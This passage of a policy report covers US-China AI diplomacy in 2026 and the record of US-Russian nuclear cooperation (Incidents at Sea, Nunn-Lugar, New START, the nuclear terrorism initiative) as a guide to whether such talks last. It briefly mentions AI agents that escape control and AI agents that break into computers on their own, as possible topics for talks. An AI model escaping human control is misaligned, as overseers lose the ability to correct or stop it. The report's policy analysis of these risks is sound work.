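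Some American specialists doubted that much more was possible. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might be close to the limit of what the relationship would allow, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. He thought competition made cooperation harder because China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal for the next meeting was a discussion of how each country sees the risks.

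### Shenzhen and after

Bessent described a slightly larger agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the official remark most relevant to joint work against misuse, because developers check for CBRN capabilities in pre-release tests. But Bessent was describing a hope for future talks, and the news report of his speech does not mention CBRN weapons. China does not appear to have published a matching statement.

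The presidents met again for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed AI and agreed that guardrails were good, but he did not say which guardrails.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He ranked this among the trip's main achievements. If China confirms it, the understanding would extend the Lima agreement from nuclear weapons to other military force. However, VOA reported that neither government had put it in any written statement.

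Without a text, it is hard to tell what the two men agreed. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human. The first version would cover a ship's defences firing automatically at an incoming missile, but the others might not. Being "involved" is also a weaker standard than the human control that the two governments agreed on in Lima, because a person who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds is involved but may not be in control. The understanding covers only military use of AI, so it would do nothing to stop a private group from using a model to make a weapon.

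Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said in the same interview that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The meeting took place anyway, and both sides spoke well of it. This is mild evidence that AI talks can continue despite disputes over chips, at least while both presidents want the wider relationship to look good.

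It is unclear whether the session promised for November took place. VOA had expected it around the APEC summit, and Greer had mentioned in September another AI meeting within a month, but there seems to be no public date, participant list or summary for either. The White House had promised only an "exchange" by November, which The Korea Times took to mean the presidents' own meeting. If so, the two governments fulfilled the promise with part of an hour-long conversation between leaders, and the specialists who would have to compare test methods may not have met.

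The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Tariffs will probably dominate because the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Neither government appears to have announced an AI session in Miami.

### CBRN risks, Russia and the wider texts

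Bessent is the main official source for the idea that the US-China dialogue will deal with weapons. In May he spoke of keeping models from non-state actors but didn't name a weapon. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that by late September he said future talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. The Turkish newspaper paraphrases him, so he may have been more or less definite than this. At most, he was listing possible topics, and the list does not include chemical, radiological or nuclear terrorism.

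Washington does not seem to have a comparable channel with Moscow on AI. The closest is a declaration that Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen on 19 November, which Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces. The three leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no date for it. The other points concern the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts, not AI. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level, so officials could in principle raise AI there. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

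Larger groups of countries have come slightly closer to addressing AI-enabled CBRN risks. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The declaration names biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields where the misuse of frontier AI, or a loss of control over it, is especially worrying. Russia did not take part. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers warned that a model might help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The United States signed that statement, but China did not. In the same year, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Both resolutions deal with civilian uses and do not single out CBRN weapons.

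The Bletchley Declaration therefore comes closest to a shared US-Chinese position on AI and biological misuse, and it predates all of the bilateral agreements. It shows that China can accept a general sentence about biotechnology. It is less clear why China did not join the Seoul statement. It may have objected to the passage on weapons, to another passage, or to a forum that its rivals had organised outside the United Nations.

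### Unofficial talks

Experts outside government have been far more specific, especially about biology. In November 2025 American and Chinese specialists met in Beijing for a Track 2 dialogue convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). The dialogue's co-chairs, Jaime Yassif of NTI and Dai Huaicheng of CACDA, signed the two groups' resulting *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026).

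The statement has seven points. The first is that preventing non-state actors from misusing biology should be a shared global priority. The statement also calls for international work to assess emerging biological risks, including those that arise where AI meets the life sciences, and for technical guardrails on AI tools for biology. Its most concrete demand is that companies that make DNA and similar molecules to order be required to screen both orders and customers. The other points cover standards for research that could be used for good or harm, exchanges for younger specialists, and what amounts to a ban on "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones.

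On paper, a Chinese arms control association has accepted almost exactly the narrow aim that Zheng proposed. But the statement addresses "the international community" and binds nobody. Even its demand for mandatory screening leaves room for each country's own laws and practices. It does not say who should test general-purpose models for dangerous biological abilities, or how. NTI says the two organisations will continue the dialogue, although Yassif has since left the post she held when she signed.

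A second group has dealt more directly with AI models. INHR, an organisation with offices in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think-tank, run a dialogue mainly on military AI. Its members include retired generals, diplomats and company staff from 13 countries, among them China, Russia and the United States. A working group on AI and biology formed in May 2024 and later produced *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, a list of 20 measures.

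Several of the group's recommendations would matter for any joint testing. It says governments should be able to test the most capable models for dangerous biological abilities themselves, but should avoid confirming a danger in the laboratory if doing so could create a real hazard. Each government should name one agency as the technical contact for other governments, and governments should share information about threats to support counter-terrorism. On open-weight models, the most sensitive subject for Chinese companies, the group asks governments only to "consider" when limits might be appropriate, and gives models trained on a great deal of sensitive biological data as its example.

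Fifteen organisations endorsed the list. Four are wholly or partly Chinese: a biosafety centre at Tianjin University, the safety organisation Concordia AI, the Horizon Insights Center and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. No Russian organisation endorsed it, although Russians belong to the wider dialogue. CNAS did not endorse it either, because its policy is not to make institutional endorsements. People took part as individuals, and the document includes a warning that it does not reflect all their views. The list is fair evidence that informed Chinese specialists will publicly support government testing of AI models, but weak evidence of what the Chinese government would sign.

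The Brookings and Tsinghua essays on non-state actors broadly agree but differ on some points, so they fall short of a joint position. Qi Haotian of the Chinese delegation sets three conditions for cooperation. It should deal with specific dangers and leave ideology aside, grow in small separate steps, and not hold back economic development. His suggested first steps include similar limits in both countries on which chemistry and biology questions models will answer, and modest technical exchanges between regulators and research institutes. Zheng would start with a government dialogue on non-state actors and then take any understanding to the United Nations, which has set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

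Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports the practical ideas but doubts that they are enough. Laboratories and computers are easier to hide than missile sites, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification system. He thinks such measures will work only if the major powers act with shared purpose, and he even says that China and Taiwan should find a formula for living together. That seems too demanding a condition for modest steps, since the United States and China reached the Lima agreement without resolving their dispute over Taiwan.

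Of Chan's three proposals, the governments have taken up only the emergency channel, and only in outline. He wanted it partly for a case in which a private group attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from the other. The September agreement might cover such an attack, but the experts who spoke to VOA mostly discussed AI agents that break into computers on their own. Chan also proposed common guidelines on what models should refuse and an exchange of information about people who have tried to misuse the models. Neither proposal appears in any text the governments have agreed on.

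## What happened to nuclear security cooperation between Washington and Moscow when relations worsened?

The dialogue between Washington and Beijing is too new to show whether it would survive a serious crisis, but Washington and Moscow have a much longer record. Since the 1960s they have worked together to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, prevent collisions between their warships, dismantle Soviet missiles and keep nuclear material away from terrorists, often while preparing to fight each other. By late 2026 most of these arrangements had stopped, for different reasons. That counts against the hopeful reading of this history, which is that specialists can go on working together whatever their leaders quarrel about.

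### A test site in the Kalahari

American and Soviet diplomats jointly drafted the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which most countries promise not to acquire such weapons. Their cooperation became routine after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. According to Bidgood and Potter's *Cold War Lessons for Contemporary U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation*, Washington sided with Moscow on strict nuclear export controls more often than with France, West Germany or Japan.

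In early July 1977 a Soviet satellite passed over a site in the Kalahari Desert where South Africa had dug two shafts for nuclear tests. On 6 August Moscow told Washington about the site and urged it to intervene. American officials checked the claim with their own intelligence. The United States and its allies then pressed South Africa, which promised that its nuclear programme was peaceful and stopped preparing the test. Soviet-American cooperation had prevented the test, but South Africa's promise was false, and it went on to build six bombs.

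Both governments took risks by cooperating. Moscow probably knew where to point its satellite because it had a spy in the South African navy, and sharing what it knew could have exposed him. Washington risked its other aims in southern Africa, including its policy on Rhodesia and Namibia. An American satellite had photographed the site on 4 July, a month before the Soviet message, but it is unclear when anyone in Washington studied the pictures. Soviet newspapers accused the United States of helping South Africa to get the bomb while Soviet officials were privately working with Americans to stop it.

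US and Soviet cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. During much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies, senior officials met every six months to discuss the issue. In *Once and Future Partners*, Potter and Bidgood (2018) argue that leaders on both sides saw that more nuclear states would serve neither country's interests. In *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, a War on the Rocks article based on the book, they also credit friendships between negotiators and government bodies that argued for cooperation, such as the now-defunct US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who worked on the NPT for the two sides, settled the scope of international inspections while hiking near Lake Geneva.

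The subject probably helped too, because the two governments were trying to restrain other countries, so neither had to open its own weapons sites, pay the other or appear beside it in public. An agreement to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists would have some of the same advantages, as long as neither side had to reveal much about its own models.

Continued meetings did not always produce results. American and Soviet experts spent more than two years on a joint draft of a treaty banning radiological weapons. They kept meeting during a dispute over American plans to deploy the neutron bomb, a warhead that kills mainly through radiation. They submitted the draft to the UN's disarmament conference, but it had dropped off the agenda by the end of the 1990s and never became a treaty.

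### Rules for warships

After a series of dangerous encounters, the U.S. and Soviet navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement, which the two countries signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, writes that they needed only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs treated it as a practical matter and kept it away from political attention. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, each side agreed to give notice, usually three to five days, of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, to report incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and to meet every year to review how the rules were working. In 1973 they added a promise not to stage mock attacks on each other's non-military ships.

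In 1980, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly review of the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement, due in Moscow on 12 May. Soviet forces had recently invaded Afghanistan, and in April the Americans complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the agreement's rules eight times around the *Harlan County*, a US Navy vessel watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponement. If the Americans stayed away, the Soviets could say that the agreement had been breached and demand a new negotiation. The review was also the place to seek redress for violations. The US delegation went to Moscow for the review.

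The Americans refused the usual lavish outings, and their Soviet hosts protested that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The talks continued for the next three years with less lavish entertainment. Earlier Soviet visitors had toured New York, but the officers who came in 1981 saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that certain kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after American officers raised them, and that the US Navy had changed the way its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after hearing Soviet complaints. Lehman was not a neutral judge of his own service's agreement, but he had no obvious reason to praise the Soviets, and he described concessions by both sides.

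In March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson. When Moscow neither apologised nor paid compensation, the Pentagon announced that it would cut or drop the social side of that year's naval talks, such as dinners and tours. The Soviets then decided not to come, and the review missed its date for the first time, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*. Both governments still said that the talks served their interests and agreed to look for another date. The newspaper's editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense* blamed the US defence secretary for the cancellation. Since the review had continued even after an invasion but was called off over social events, the officers may have cared about being treated as equals as much as about the agenda.

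The reviews later resumed and outlasted the Soviet Union. The two navies met in November 2013, but Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014 caused a longer gap, and they next met in Naples in June 2015, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Talks on Avoiding Accidental Clashes*. They met in Moscow in 2016 and in Washington in 2019, missed 2020 because of the pandemic, and met again in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Neither navy seems to have announced a review since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The agreement is still in force, so its rules apply even if the navies are no longer meeting to review compliance.

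### Paying to dismantle an arsenal

When the Soviet Union collapsed, its nuclear weapons were spread across four new countries, and guards and scientists at many sites went unpaid. Congress responded in 1991 with Cooperative Threat Reduction, often called Nunn-Lugar after the senators who sponsored it, which paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons and materials. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency published a running count of what the programme had eliminated in its *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013).

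| Item | Number around 1994 | Eliminated by 31 May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |

The count covers the former Soviet Union and Albania, not just Russia. It includes all the missiles and warheads in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which gave up the weapons they had inherited. The agency says the programme destroyed 2,531 missiles and thereby deactivated "up to 7,616" warheads. "Deactivated" here means only that those missiles could no longer carry the warheads, and the scorecard does not show how many warheads were dismantled. Some of the missiles would have been eliminated without the programme, because they were old and arms control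 treaties required cuts, but Russia in the 1990s might have done the work more slowly and guarded what was left less well.

Scientists ran a second strand of the work. In 1992 the directors of American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites, and their staffs, some of whom had met in 1988 while measuring nuclear tests together, began joint projects. Siegfried Hecker, who then directed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, later collected the participants' accounts in the book *Doomed to Cooperate*. The US Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration managed programmes of this kind. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, the programmes improved the protection of stored warheads and of nuclear material at civilian, naval and weapons sites, and helped Russia shut down the reactors that made plutonium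 for weapons.

### The 2013 lapse

American contractors could work at Russian sites only under a legal document called the umbrella agreement. It had nearly collapsed in 2006, and in autumn 2012 Russia told Washington it would not renew the agreement again. The Arms Control Association reports that program managers delayed or halted many projects for months while the two governments negotiated.

Russia objected to the agreement because it protected American firms and officials from almost all legal liability, even for accidents they caused. According to Digges (2013) of the environmental group Bellona, Moscow was also tired of looking like a charity case and thought the programme gave Washington too many military secrets. The analyst Brian Finlay called the programme "an enduring political embarrassment for Moscow." By the time it raised these objections, Russia was much richer than it had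 been in the 1990s and could pay for more of the work itself.

On 14 June 2013, three days before the umbrella agreement expired, the two governments signed a narrower replacement under an existing multilateral accord. Russia now had to notify the United States of any claim for damages and allow 90 days for the two sides to reach an understanding before going to court, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back*. The Russian analyst Alexei Arbatov, who had not seen the text, expected it to deal mostly with sharing advice on safety and accounting, and hardly at all with dismantling weapons. Former senator Sam Nunn welcomed the deal but noted that cooperation on chemical and biological weapons would not continue, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia Sign New Anti-Proliferation Deal* (2013).

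The umbrella agreement expired nine months before Russia annexed Crimea, and relations in 2012 were cool rather than hostile, so no sudden crisis ended it. Its terms had suited a bankrupt government and a rich donor, and Russia dropped them once it could afford to. By then the programme had already met about 82% of its target for warheads. Dismantled missiles also stay dismantled when relations worsen, whereas shared results about AI models would soon be outdated because developers release new models every few months.

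### Crimea and the plutonium agreement

The Ukraine crisis disrupted the narrower arrangement almost at once. In April 2014 the Energy Department stopped all activity under a 2013 agreement on joint research between nuclear laboratories, and Oswald (2014), in *U.S. Nuclear Agency Reviewing All Russia Projects, Given Ukraine Crisis*, reported that the department was reviewing its other work with Russia. In December, Congress barred the department from spending its non-proliferation money on new contracts in Russia unless the energy secretary granted a waiver. Late in 2014 Russia announced that it would suspend most cooperation on the security of nuclear materials on its territory, and in 2016 it stayed away from the last of President Obama's nuclear security summits.

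Both sides cut their nuclear security cooperation, and on the American side the laboratory projects were among the first to go. Washington wanted to punish Russia, and joint research was easy to withhold. This was an odd choice if the projects were meant to protect Americans from stolen nuclear material. But stopping a visible project with a rival lets officials show immediately that they are doing something, while the added risk of theft is small in any one year and hard to see.

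The plutonium agreement lasted slightly longer. Under a deal signed in 2000 and amended in 2010, each country promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, together enough for about 17,000 weapons. Russia would burn its share in a type of reactor it was already developing. The United States would make its share into fuel for ordinary power stations, at a plant under construction in South Carolina. The plant ran far over budget, and in 2016 the Obama administration proposed instead to mix the plutonium with an inert material and bury it, which it said would be decades quicker and much cheaper.

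Moscow objected that burying the plutonium was not equivalent to using it in a reactor. Reactor use changes plutonium's composition and makes it less suited to weapons, while diluted plutonium keeps its weapons-grade composition and could in principle be dug up and separated. The Energy Department replied that recovering it would be prohibitively expensive. The agreement required both sides to approve any change of method. Reif (2016), in *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement*, reports that formal talks had not begun, because Moscow was waiting to see whether Congress would insist on finishing the plant. Pavel Podvig, who runs the research site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025), says that Washington decided not to wait for the approval it clearly needed, and calls this one of the relatively rare cases in which the United States was the one to violate an agreement.

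President Putin suspended the plutonium disposal agreement on 3 October 2016. His decree, translated in IPFM's *Decree by the President of the Russian Federation* (2016), cited "unfriendly actions" by the United States and its failure to dispose of plutonium as promised. His conditions for resuming the agreement were much broader. He wanted the United States to lift its sanctions over Ukraine, compensate Russia for the damage they had done, and reduce its forces in the countries that had joined NATO since 2000. Any American president was unlikely to accept these terms for the sake of plutonium disposal. Diplomats use the term "linkage" when one side makes cooperation on one matter depend on the other side's conduct in another.

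It is hard to say whether the change of method or the quarrel over Ukraine mattered more. Podvig thinks Russia cared little about the plutonium but did care that Washington had ignored a legal obligation. The conditions suggest that Moscow mainly wanted leverage over sanctions. Both can be true, since an American breach gave Putin a respectable reason for something he may have wanted to do anyway.

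The agreement also never legally entered into force, because the Russian government never officially published the ratification law that the president signed in 2011, according to IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025). Disposal was not due to begin until 2018. Putin signed the law that formally ended Russia's participation on 27 October 2025. His 2016 decree said that the plutonium would not be used for military purposes, and that promise seems to still hold, since nothing has revoked it. Podvig finds this reassuring simply because both countries have far more weapons-grade plutonium than they know how to use.

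In the same week of October 2016, Russia formally suspended the laboratory research agreement, on which the Americans had stopped work two and a half years earlier. It also ended a 2010 agreement on studying how to convert six Russian research reactors from highly enriched uranium to a safer fuel. Its foreign ministry said that in such sensitive areas "we can no longer trust Washington". But Moscow kept the general agreement that allows nuclear trade between the two countries, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Russia Suspends, Terminates Nuclear Agreements with the United States* (2016). This may be because Russia sells nuclear fuel and reactors around the world.

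Similar work outside Russia lasted longer. Since the early 2000s, Washington and Moscow had helped other countries return Soviet-supplied reactor fuel made of highly enriched uranium to Russia, to keep it from being stolen. This continued after Russia annexed Crimea, and Poland sent back its last such fuel in September 2016, weeks before Russia suspended the plutonium agreement. Noah Mayhew's chapter in *End of an Era* (Potter and Bidgood, 2021) is about the endurance of this cooperation. The fuel returns involved the same two governments and the same kind of uranium as the abandoned reactor studies, but the sites belonged to other countries, and Russia was receiving its own material rather than American inspection or advice.

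### The last arms control treaty

New START, which the two presidents signed in Prague in April 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and the two exchanged thousands of notifications about missile and bomber movements. A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, met to settle problems. Inspections continued through the Crimea crisis but stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, when relations were poor but neither side had broken with the treaty.

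In February 2021 the two countries extended the treaty for five years without having resumed inspections. The commission met for the last time that October. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Washington wanted to restart inspections, but in August 2022 Moscow closed its sites to them, saying sanctions and travel restrictions gave American inspectors an unfair advantage. In November Moscow called off a commission meeting in Cairo the day before it was due to start.

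Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He complained that the United States wanted to inspect Russian bases while, he claimed, the West was helping Ukraine attack them. Russia said it would still observe the treaty's limits on nuclear forces. The United States stopped sending its own data and notifications later that spring. From then on neither government could check the other's claims on the ground, though satellites still gave them a good view of silos and submarine bases.

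New START expired three years later, on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but President Trump did not accept and said he wanted wider talks that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The night before the treaty expired, negotiators discussed continuing to observe its limits, but neither president had approved the idea, and it was unclear whether it would include any checks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Just before the expiry, Liang and Kimball (2026) wrote in *New START on the Brink* that no talks on a successor were in prospect.

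New START was the most intrusive arrangement, yet it survived Russia's annexation of Crimea when the laboratory work did not. This is evidence against the view that access to secret sites makes cooperation fragile. New START was a binding treaty with reciprocal inspections, and both sides gained from knowing what forces the other had. But it could not survive a pause in inspections. Once the pandemic had stopped them, Moscow could refuse to restart them, which was a much smaller step than expelling inspectors would have been.

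### Nuclear terrorism

The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism is the closest nuclear precedent for cooperation against AI misuse, because it dealt only with non-state actors. Presidents Vladimir Putin and George W. Bush announced it in St Petersburg in July 2006. Thirteen countries adopted its principles that autumn, and it grew to about 90 members. Its working groups ran exercises and workshops on detecting smuggled material, tracing where material came from and responding to an attack. The United States and Russia led it jointly, and new members needed approval from both.

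The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism continued to work well through the Crimea crisis. In June 2015, while both governments were cutting their work on nuclear security inside Russia, its members met in Helsinki and kept the two countries as joint leaders. In March 2016 Russia joined the United States and seven others in a statement on the initiative's work for a summit that Russia was boycotting, according to NTI's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*. Putin's message to the 2019 meeting praised members for continuing "despite a difficult global situation," as Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *President Putin Affirms Importance of GICNT* (2019) reports. Russia was a host and a leader in the initiative, whereas it had received aid in the threat reduction programme.

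In 2022 the initiative paused all official meetings until further notice. A paper published by NTI (2025) attributes this to the "inability of the United States and Russia to maintain joint leadership." Both countries still feared nuclear terrorism, and fighting around Ukrainian nuclear plants had, if anything, increased the danger. But American officials could not easily appear with Russian ones at an international meeting, and the rules gave nobody else the authority to continue the work. Other governments created the Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism, which the State Department said filled the gap, according to a notice carried by Actmedia, a Romanian news agency. However, the new forum still leaves a gap if it does not include Russia, which has the largest stock of nuclear weapons.

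This case weakens the argument that limiting cooperation to counterterrorism will protect it from politics. The limit may have helped in 2014, but it did not in 2022. The practical work might have continued if the chair had rotated or a third country had held it.

### What is left in late 2026

Some exchange of information continued after New START ended. Under a separate 1988 agreement, each country tells the other at least 24 hours before it launches a long-range ballistic missile from land or sea, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. In March 2023 a Russian deputy foreign minister seemed to say that all notifications had stopped, but his ministry then explained that those under the 1988 agreement would continue. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the analyst Mark Schneider as saying "We don't get notifications," but he was describing New START. There is no public sign that either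 government has dropped the 1988 agreement.

The most senior military contacts are also recovering. On the day New START expired, the two sides agreed in Abu Dhabi to restore high-level communication between their armed forces. That channel had been closed since autumn 2021, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026). The two sides still spoke occasionally while it was closed. Their defence chiefs talked for an hour in May 2022, and in late 2024 Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, called his American counterpart to warn him of a live-fire exercise in the Mediterranean, according to ClickOrlando's *Russia's top military officer gave his US counterpart advance notice* (2024). It was their first call in more than a year.

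Scientific contact has not recovered in the same way. In June 2022 the White House told federal agencies to wind down research with Russian state institutes, and many of the people who ran the laboratory projects have since retired. It is unclear whether any reactor fuel has returned to Russia with American help since the invasion. The nuclear dialogue promised in the Shenzhen declaration has no date.

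### Does technical cooperation outlive politics?

In 2018 Potter and Bidgood recommended that Washington and Moscow renew their work on technical subjects such as verification, because these had historically been less affected by high politics than other nuclear matters. Events since then have not supported that idea. Verification under New START stopped while the treaty's limits were still in force. The laboratory projects, which were about as technical as cooperation can be, had already been among the first to stop in 2014.

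Scholars who want to learn how rivals cooperate, such as Potter and Bidgood, study cases in which rivals did cooperate. Those studies are good evidence of how cooperation works but much weaker evidence of how often it lasts. Estimating that would require a list of everything the two governments tried, including talks that failed early and left few records. The selection below has the same fault, because it includes only arrangements that got far enough for someone to write about them.

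The answer also depends on when one looks. In June 2021, New START had recently been extended by five years, the two navies had met in Moscow a few weeks earlier, and the initiative on nuclear terrorism had a meeting planned in Hungary. All three could then have been cited as evidence that technical cooperation continues when political relations worsen, but the meetings in all three cases had stopped by the end of 2022.

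The arrangements between Washington and Moscow that lasted longest treated the two sides as equals and gave each an immediate benefit of its own, such as fewer collisions or fewer false alarms. They also tended to need little money and little public friendship. Arrangements that depended on one side's aid, mostly one-way access or leaders appearing together were easier to end. Cai Cuihong's objection to American rules for assessing AI resembles Russia's 2012 complaint, even though China does not need American money.

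This pattern, however, was found after the outcomes were known, in about ten cases that are not independent, since Crimea and the invasion of Ukraine account for most of the failures. The Cold War arrangements may also have lasted partly because they faced smaller shocks. Afghanistan was a distant war for the United States, while the war in Ukraine is in Europe and directly involves American weapons and sanctions. The table lists each case with a judgement about the main cause.

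| Arrangement | Shock | Outcome | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on the spread of nuclear weapons | Afghanistan, 1979 | Continued through much of the 1980s | Shared aim, directed at other countries and pursued in private |
| Incidents at Sea agreement | Afghanistan, 1979; Nicholson killing, 1985; Crimea, 2014; Ukraine, 2022 | In force; reviews interrupted in 1985 and 2014, none announced since 2021 | Direct benefit to both navies, on equal terms |
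| Cooperative Threat Reduction umbrella agreement | Dispute over terms, 2012–13 | Lapsed in June 2013; narrower replacement | Liability, access to secrets and Russian pride |
| Nuclear material security inside Russia | Crimea, 2014 | Mostly ended by 2015 | Cuts by both sides |
| Laboratory research agreement of 2013 | Crimea, 2014 | US stopped work in 2014; Russia suspended it in 2016 | Easy way for Washington to punish Russia |
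| Studies on converting Russian research reactors | Sanctions over Ukraine | Russia ended them in 2016 | Retaliation and distrust at sensitive sites |
| Plutonium agreement | US change of method; sanctions | Suspended in 2016, ended in 2025 | Disputed breach, then linkage to sanctions |
| Return of reactor fuel from third countries | Crimea, 2014; Ukraine, 2022 | Continued after 2014; unclear since 2022 | No access needed to Russian weapons sites |
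| New START | Pandemic, 2020; Ukraine, 2022 | Survived Crimea; suspended in 2023, expired in 2026 | Inspections never restarted after a pause; war |
| Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism | Crimea, 2014; Ukraine, 2022 | Survived the first; paused since 2022 | Depended on joint US-Russian leadership |
| Missile launch notifications | New START suspension, 2023 | Russia said it would continue; no public sign of an end | Cheap protection against a false alarm |

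## How have other nuclear rivals fared?

Washington and Beijing lack the similar-sized arsenals and decades of treaties that Washington and Moscow had, so their own record of nuclear cooperation is probably a better guide to what they could manage on AI. India and Pakistan exchange nuclear information every year, although they fought as recently as 2025. Argentina and Brazil, which came close to a nuclear race around 1980, now inspect each other's nuclear plants.

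### Weapons scientists and the Cox Report

American and Chinese weapons scientists began meeting soon after their countries restored relations in the 1970s. Yang Fujia, a Shanghai physicist with close ties to China's bomb programme, visited the Los Alamos laboratory in 1978 and later invited Americans to Chinese weapons sites. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes a 1990 visit to the Lop Nur test site by five Americans, three of whom had links to intelligence analysis. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), what such visitors learned about the rock and tunnel depth later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

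Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, went to China twice in 1994, mainly because he worried that someone might steal nuclear material there. At a civilian institute in Beijing he found security "lax or non-existent". That July the State Department approved exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. It limited them at first to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear material, and officials from six agencies oversaw the work. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 specialists from both countries spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to guard and account for nuclear material.

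The exchanges ended the following year. In 1998 a committee of the US House of Representatives, led by Christopher Cox, had begun investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October it widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. A Chinese informant had brought the CIA evidence in 1995 that China held detailed information on the W-88, a warhead carried by American submarines. The committee's public report, released on 25 May 1999, accused China of stealing designs for the most advanced American warheads. It also said that laboratory visits helped China target American weapons scientists. Di Capua (1999) quotes and disputes this charge in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*.

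China probably obtained American warhead secrets by spying. A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah, reporting to the Director of Central Intelligence, concluded that it had, and that the information had probably sped up Chinese weapons development. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. Beijing denied stealing anything and said plenty of information on American weapons was public, according to the Arms Control Association.

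The evidence against the exchange programme is much weaker. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) point out in *The Cox Committee Report* that the Jeremiah panel could not determine how much China had learned from spying, scientific contacts, publications, leaks or its own research. The programme's joint projects began two years after the informant came forward, so they cannot explain the information he brought, although earlier visits might. Di Capua says American officials recognised the risk of spying from the start and acted to control it, and that the Cox Report ignores those controls. He worked on China at one of the laboratories, so he was defending his own employer. The Jeremiah panel, which had less at stake, also saw possible value in the contacts for weapons safety and for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

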